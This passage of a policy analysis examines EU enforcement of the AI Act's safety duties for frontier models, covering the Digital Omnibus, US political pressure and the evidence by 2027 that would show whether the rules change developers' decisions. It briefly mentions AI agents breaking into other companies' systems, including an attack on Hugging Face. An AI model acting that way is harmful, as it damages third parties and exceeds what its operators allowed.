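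The Office has no comparable power to carry out inspections or impose daily penalties when it enforces Article 55. It could therefore search OpenAI's Dublin office to find out whether ChatGPT marks its output properly, but not to find out whether OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of a model. The amended Act allows officials to use what they find in an inspection "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Since "this Regulation" means the whole AI Act, the Office could argue that evidence from an inspection of ChatGPT may also support a case under Article 55. OpenAI would probably object that the Office had used the inspection to get round the narrower rules for models.

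The Omnibus also requires the Office to receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. A recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts planned for 2027 start with one-year contracts.

### Does the Omnibus show that the EU will yield?

Critics saw the May deal as a surrender to business (Vaid Dhulia, 2026, *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules*). Reuters reported the view that Europe was "caving in to Big Tech" (2026, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*).

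The claim that political pressure delayed the rules is partly right. The companies had asked for a two-year delay to the high-risk duties, and they got 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for systems in products. The Commission had publicly ruled out any pause, so its assurances about the frontier rules also deserve some caution. But the missing standards were a real problem, and the law that postponed the duties also added a ban. Legislators wrote it after users of xAI's Grok had produced millions of sexualised images, and it applies to frontier developers whose systems lack adequate safeguards against such use.

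The frontier rules started on time, which is some evidence against the broadest version of the criticism, though not decisive. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the duties for models had applied for more than three months, and the proposal text published by the Council of the EU described them as "already applicable". Suspending a duty that already applies is harder to justify than postponing a future one. Legislators could more easily have postponed the fines, but they didn't. However, most of the European companies that campaigned for a pause had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules.

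Frontier developers may not need a postponement. They already write their own risk acceptance criteria, and they gain more from a regulator that takes years over each case than from a few extra months before the rules apply.

The August 2027 deadline for older models to comply is the date most exposed to another postponement. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, but a law that only changes dates can pass much faster. In 2025 the EU took about seven weeks to agree to delay its rules on companies' sustainability reporting. The 2027 deadline could therefore still be postponed, even though there was no proposal to do so in early December 2026.

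### Pressure from Washington

The EU's drive for simpler rules began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Council's final vote, traces the drive to concerns about European competitiveness and to a declaration in Budapest in November 2024, in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". American pressure didn't start the drive, though Trump's government may have strengthened it.

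The US government has since gone beyond complaints. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. That month, US trade officials threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target.

The Commission still announced the €890 million fine on Google in July 2026. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. The earlier threats may have affected the size of the fine. It was about 0.25 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, while the Commission's 2017 fine over Google's shopping service was about 3 per cent. The difference would be consistent with the Commission having become more cautious. But it imposed the two fines under different laws and for different conduct,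 so the comparison can't show that Trump was the reason.

There is better evidence that pressure can affect timing. In September 2025 the press reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up a different Google fine, over online advertising, because of trade talks with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction. Bloomberg reported that they might increase tensions with the United States, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies and has made American dominance in AI a central aim. The Commission could not easily avoid this accusation by choosing another target, since most frontier developers are American. It could point out that Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack, is also American, but the US government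 could reply that an attack by one American company's agents on another is a matter for the United States.

### Has pressure changed a decision on frontier models?

No public evidence shows that American pressure has made the Commission drop or soften a decision about a frontier model. The strongest sign that outsiders influenced the rules' content is still the loss of whistleblower protection from the Code, and Campos suspected that a company rather than a government caused it.

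It is harder to tell whether political pressure has slowed enforcement. The Commission didn't question OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the summer's incidents until October or November, and Bloomberg's sources said that proceedings might slip to January. Fear of retaliation could explain both, but so could the safety team's small size (38 people), its unfamiliar powers, and the difficulty of preparing an argument about whether the Act covers models under development. Bloomberg's sources didn't attribute the possible delay to American pressure.

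Political pressure may succeed without the public ever learning of it, for example if an official narrows a request because a commissioner is worried about tariffs. But the dispute over the advertising fine reached the press within days, so if commissioners had overruled the AI Office on a case as prominent as OpenAI's, there is a fair chance somebody would have leaked it.

### Pressure to enforce

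The summer's incidents gave those who want strict enforcement a much stronger case. Before July 2026 they mostly had to argue from what models might do. According to Uuk, the November open letter to the European Council cited models with dangerous hacking abilities, above all Mythos, and attacks by AI systems on European computer systems. If the letter is right about European victims, the Commission can present enforcement as protecting Europeans, which is harder to dismiss as an attack on American business. But that month the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents had affected the EU.

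The letter also asked EU leaders to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, and argued that its recommendations would benefit European companies.

American politics has become less uniformly hostile to such ideas. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weaker Trump would make one easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the EU was also working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often crossed borders and were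 likely to happen again.

This push could help enforcement, because a case against OpenAI would show other governments that the EU takes its own rules seriously. It could also hinder enforcement, because the Commission might hold a case back if it thought an agreement with Washington was close. Trump can also still threaten tariffs, whoever controls Congress.

Europe's leaders have so far paid at least as much attention to catching up in AI as to controlling it. They held their first in-depth discussion of the technology at an informal meeting in Dublin in autumn 2026, The Brussels Times reported. They heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, von der Leyen spoke mainly about business use of AI, large computing centres and investment. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen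 in Belgium, when the Commission will have had enforcement powers for just over six months.

On 30 November von der Leyen received a blueprint for using more AI in European industry, which the Commission had brought forward from March 2027. According to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), it contains ten proposals and sets four conditions for carrying them out, including simpler regulation and the certification of AI models. Certification could add a check on developers. For the hospitals, farms and factories the blueprint is meant to help, simpler regulation would mostly mean lighter rules for AI systems. But any new law amending the AI Act would give governments and Parliament another chance to change Article 55, which they left unchanged in 2026.

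## What evidence by the end of 2027 would settle the question?

Unless legislators amend Article 55 soon, 2027 will be the first full calendar year in which the Commission can fine frontier developers for breaching their safety duties. By the end of that year, there should be enough evidence to rule out some of the answers people now give, though perhaps not to prove one.

The Code of Practice includes no measure of its own success. In the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, the drafters left out key performance indicators (figures for tracking whether a policy works), told readers not to expect any in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Officials therefore receive many documents but have no agreed figure for judging the results.

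### Three hypotheses

Most of the arguments about the regime come down to one of these:

- The decisions hypothesis is that the rules change how developers test and protect their models, and sometimes whether they release them.
- The paperwork hypothesis is that developers write new documents but make the same decisions as before.
- The cost hypothesis is that the rules cost more, in money, delays and models that Europeans can't use, than any gain in safety is worth.

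The decisions and paperwork hypotheses can't both be true of the same decision, but each could be true of a different company. The cost hypothesis is compatible with either. If a company holds back a harmless model for two months because of Article 55, the rules have changed a decision and probably done more harm than good. Proof that the rules change decisions therefore wouldn't show whether the industry's complaint is justified. That would also require comparing the costs with the gain in safety, which is hard because much of that gain is accidents that didn't happen.

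### What to look for

The table leaves out new frameworks and new headings in old ones, because all three hypotheses predict those.

| What to look for | Who would publish it, and when | If the rules change decisions | If they only produce paperwork | If they cost more than they gain | Known in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal decision that a developer breached a safety duty | The Commission, probably not before 2028 | It concerns weak tests or safeguards, which the developer then improves | None, or only over missing documents | It punishes a lapse that put nobody at risk | Bloomberg reported plans for proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic |
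| An order to add safeguards, or to restrict or recall a model | The Commission, at any time | At least one, or binding commitments instead | None | The Commission restricts a model that proves harmless | None |
| A release that a developer delays, giving EU law as the reason | The developer, at launch | The model arrives with better safeguards | Very rare | The model arrives late and unchanged | GovAI found no strong evidence of delays due to the AI Act up to May 2026 |
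| An evaluation of a model by the AI Office | The Commission or the developer, at any time | It finds a weakness, and the developer fixes it | None, or nothing changes afterwards | It repeats tests the developer had already done | None |
| A safety framework that changes after the Office objects | The developer, in a public summary or changelog | The new criteria would have delayed an earlier model | The wording changes but the criteria don't | The developer adds procedures that don't reduce risk | None |
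| Compliance of models released before August 2025 | Developers or the Commission, from 2 August 2027 | Developers test the models again and add safeguards | Developers file documents for them | Developers withdraw safe models that people still use | Not yet due |
| A court challenge | The Court of Justice, within months of a decision | A developer contests an order that would hold back a model | None, because there is little to contest | The court finds a measure disproportionate | The Commission had announced no order or fine to contest |
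| A signatory leaving the Code | The developer or the Commission, at any time | A developer leaves when the Code would make it hold back a model | Nobody leaves | Smaller developers leave and cite the cost | Soares listed the same seven signatories in July |
| Numbers of serious incidents | The AI Office, if it chooses to | Developers notice incidents sooner and stop repeating them | Reports arrive, but the same failures recur | Most reports concern trivial events | The Commission said it lacked an overall picture |
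| What developers spend on compliance | Developers or researchers, at any time | Much of the money pays for tests and safeguards | Most of it pays for documents | The cost drives smaller developers out of the EU | No public estimate |

The most informative event would be a developer saying that it had held back a model because of EU law, and later releasing it with better safeguards. If the developer released the model unchanged, the delay would support the cost hypothesis instead. The developer's statement would be more credible if it included an embarrassing admission, for example that the model had failed the company's own risk acceptance criteria.

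Changing a framework after an objection is strong evidence that the rules constrain the developer only if the change would have altered a decision. In the invented example of a model that broke into 46 of 100 networks, widening the safety margin from three networks to ten would have turned a release into a delay. If every model passes easily under both the old and the new criteria, the change has no effect on which models the developer releases.

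The deadline of 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 probably won't be a clean test, because developers will have retired many of those models by then anyway in favour of better ones. Open models are harder to withdraw. Meta has said that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released for download in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Meta can't recall the copies that people already have, and it hasn't signed the Code, so it will have to justify its own method of complying. Its explanation to the AI Office would be better evidence than the retirement of an old chatbot, but the public may never see it.

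### Evidence that says little

A fine for a late answer would show that the AI Office enforces its deadlines. That matters because the office depends on companies for information, but the fine would be almost no evidence of whether their models are safe. A fine for a misleading answer about an incident would be better evidence, particularly if the truth was that the company had ignored a warning from its own staff.

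The absence of fines is even less informative, because it is consistent with full compliance, no enforcement, or a case still under way. If the Commission takes as long as it did with X under the Digital Services Act, its first fine under the AI Act will come in late 2028, so few or no fines are likely by December 2027 under all three hypotheses.

How the European Commission closes a case could be more useful evidence. Its procedural rules require it to adopt a decision closing proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen the case if the company breaks binding commitments or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A closing decision that lists new safeguards would be good evidence of constraint, even without a fine. Proceedings that stay open throughout 2027 without any news would support neither side.

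Court challenges are also weak evidence, because large companies routinely appeal against large fines and would do so whether or not the rules had affected their models. Their arguments may be more useful. If a developer shows the court how much revenue it lost by holding back a model, that is evidence that the rules constrained it, and perhaps that they cost too much. Arguing only that the Act doesn't cover laboratory tests would show neither. A judgment is unlikely by the end of 2027.

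### An illustrative calculation

A simple way to weigh evidence is to ask how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability if the rules change decisions ÷ probability if they only produce paperwork)

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the rules change decisions and that they only produce paperwork. If the rules change decisions, this person sees a 60 per cent chance that the AI Office will get at least one developer to adopt stricter criteria by the end of 2027. If the rules only produce paperwork, the chance is 10 per cent. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the public would hear of such a change, the chances of the public seeing one are 30 and 5 per cent.

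| What the public sees by the end of 2027 | Probability if the rules change decisions | Probability if they only produce paperwork | Ratio | Resulting probability that the rules change decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criteria after an objection | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| No such change | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |
| A fine for a late answer | 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 56% |
| No fine of any kind | 85% | 91% | 0.93 | 48% |

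One public change of criteria raises this person's probability from 50 to 86 per cent. A fine for a late answer, or no fine at all, changes it by only a few points. Other people will choose different numbers, but the absence of fines would be important only if those numbers were quite strange.

Secrecy also makes the absence of a reported change weaker evidence. If the public were certain to hear of any such change, the probability of seeing none would be 40 per cent under the decisions hypothesis and 90 per cent under the paperwork hypothesis. Seeing none would then reduce the probability that the rules change decisions to 31 per cent, instead of 42 per cent.

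Multiplying the ratios for several observations works only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. They often won't be, because a developer that adopts stricter criteria may avoid a fine by doing so. The calculation also leaves out the cost hypothesis, which needs separate evidence about money and delays.

### What stays hidden

Much of the best evidence is in documents that the Code's signatories send to the AI Office and that the public can't read. Samwald and colleagues note that the Act's confidentiality provision, Article 78, covers this information. Once the Commission opens proceedings, its procedural rules also generally forbid it to disclose business secrets from the file. So the public could learn that a company had broken the law without learning how its model had scored.

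The Code requires each signatory to reassess its framework every year and to record every instance when it didn't follow the framework, and why. That document would come close to answering the question for a single company. A serious incident or near miss can require an earlier reassessment, even if it involved another company's similar model, so the attack on Hugging Face may have required reassessments at several developers.

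If a company's assessments show that it wanted to release a model but waited because its framework didn't allow the release, that would be evidence that the rules affect companies' decisions. Repeated exceptions to the framework would suggest that the rules mainly produce paperwork. But the Code's rule on sending frameworks to the AI Office mentions only the frameworks and their updates, so officials may have to ask for the assessments.

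The public may learn more about chatbots than about the models behind them. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and commitments for the AI systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties. This duty doesn't cover decisions about models, though the Commission could still publish them.

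Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a filter fails would help people get past it. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more company documents wouldn't be enough, since public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

American investigations may reveal some of what the Commission can't publish. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in November that several US states were also investigating, ECO reported. If one of those cases reached court, it could produce internal messages showing why a developer did or didn't delay a model.

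### Disclosure that would help

The AI Office could publish incident figures twice a year without naming companies. The most useful would be the number of serious incidents, how many affected the EU, how long each went unnoticed, and whether the developer or an outsider discovered it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission has had a standard reporting form for systemic-risk models since 4 November 2025. The form should make the reports easier to add up. The Office already does some of this work. Uuk reports that in November the Office presented a review of recent AI developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society.

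A rise in the totals might mean more accidents or better detection. The delay between an incident and its discovery is easier to interpret. It was probably about three months for Anthropic's earliest break-in. If the typical delay fell to a few days in 2027, developers would be watching their models more closely, though the break-ins of 2026 might have prompted this even without the law.

Summaries of the Office's findings would help even more. The Office could report how many frameworks it had examined, how many it had objected to and how many became stricter afterwards. It could also give the range of safety margins for each of the four compulsory risks. There are so few developers that outsiders might identify individual companies, so the Office might have to combine some figures. Under Article 56, as amended by the Omnibus, the Commission and the AI Board must already monitor whether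 signatories achieve the Code's objectives, but the article requires the Commission to publish only its assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

### How researchers would measure the effect

Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include her public list of judgement calls, which would also let the Office follow each company's choices over time. She thinks officials could write a first version now, because her examples all come from public documents.

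Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with published summaries that state what the auditors examined, what they concluded and why, and how confident they were. They also want AI companies, insurers and others to pay for public studies of the number and quality of audits. For the leading developers, they recommend their second-lowest level of assurance as a near-term goal, and progress towards it could be checked at the end of 2027. Reaching that level would show that outside scrutiny had improved, but not that the EU was responsible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily.

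Neither proposal separates the effect of EU law from other causes. One fairly cheap way to try would be to score companies' safety frameworks again in late 2027, using SaferAI's 65 criteria from 2025. Researchers could compare the change in scores on criteria that match only the Code with the change on criteria that match neither the Code nor California's SB 53. If scores rose by 15 percentage points on the first group and five on the second, the ten-point difference would be a rough estimate of the Code's effect. The estimate would be too high if companies had found the first group easier to meet anyway. It would also measure only what companies write, so it couldn't show whether the Code changed their decisions or only their paperwork.

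### When the official reviews are due

The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If that period runs from the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027. The deadline for older models falls a few weeks later, so the review may come too early to cover how developers met that deadline.

The reviews of the Act itself come later. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives these dates:

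- By 2 August 2028, the Commission must report on how well the AI Office works and whether it needs more powers or resources.
- By 2 August 2029, it must publish a review of the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
- By 2 August 2031, it must report on how enforcement has gone.

The Commission also reviews the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and it published the first of these reviews on 22 May 2026. These annual reviews don't cover frontier developers' duties, so the Code's review is the only official review of the frontier rules scheduled before the end of 2027.

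The 2028 report will have a weakness, because the Commission will be judging one of its own departments. But Article 112 requires the Commission to take account of findings from Parliament, the Council and other relevant sources. Researchers who want their measurements to influence the report need to collect them during 2027.
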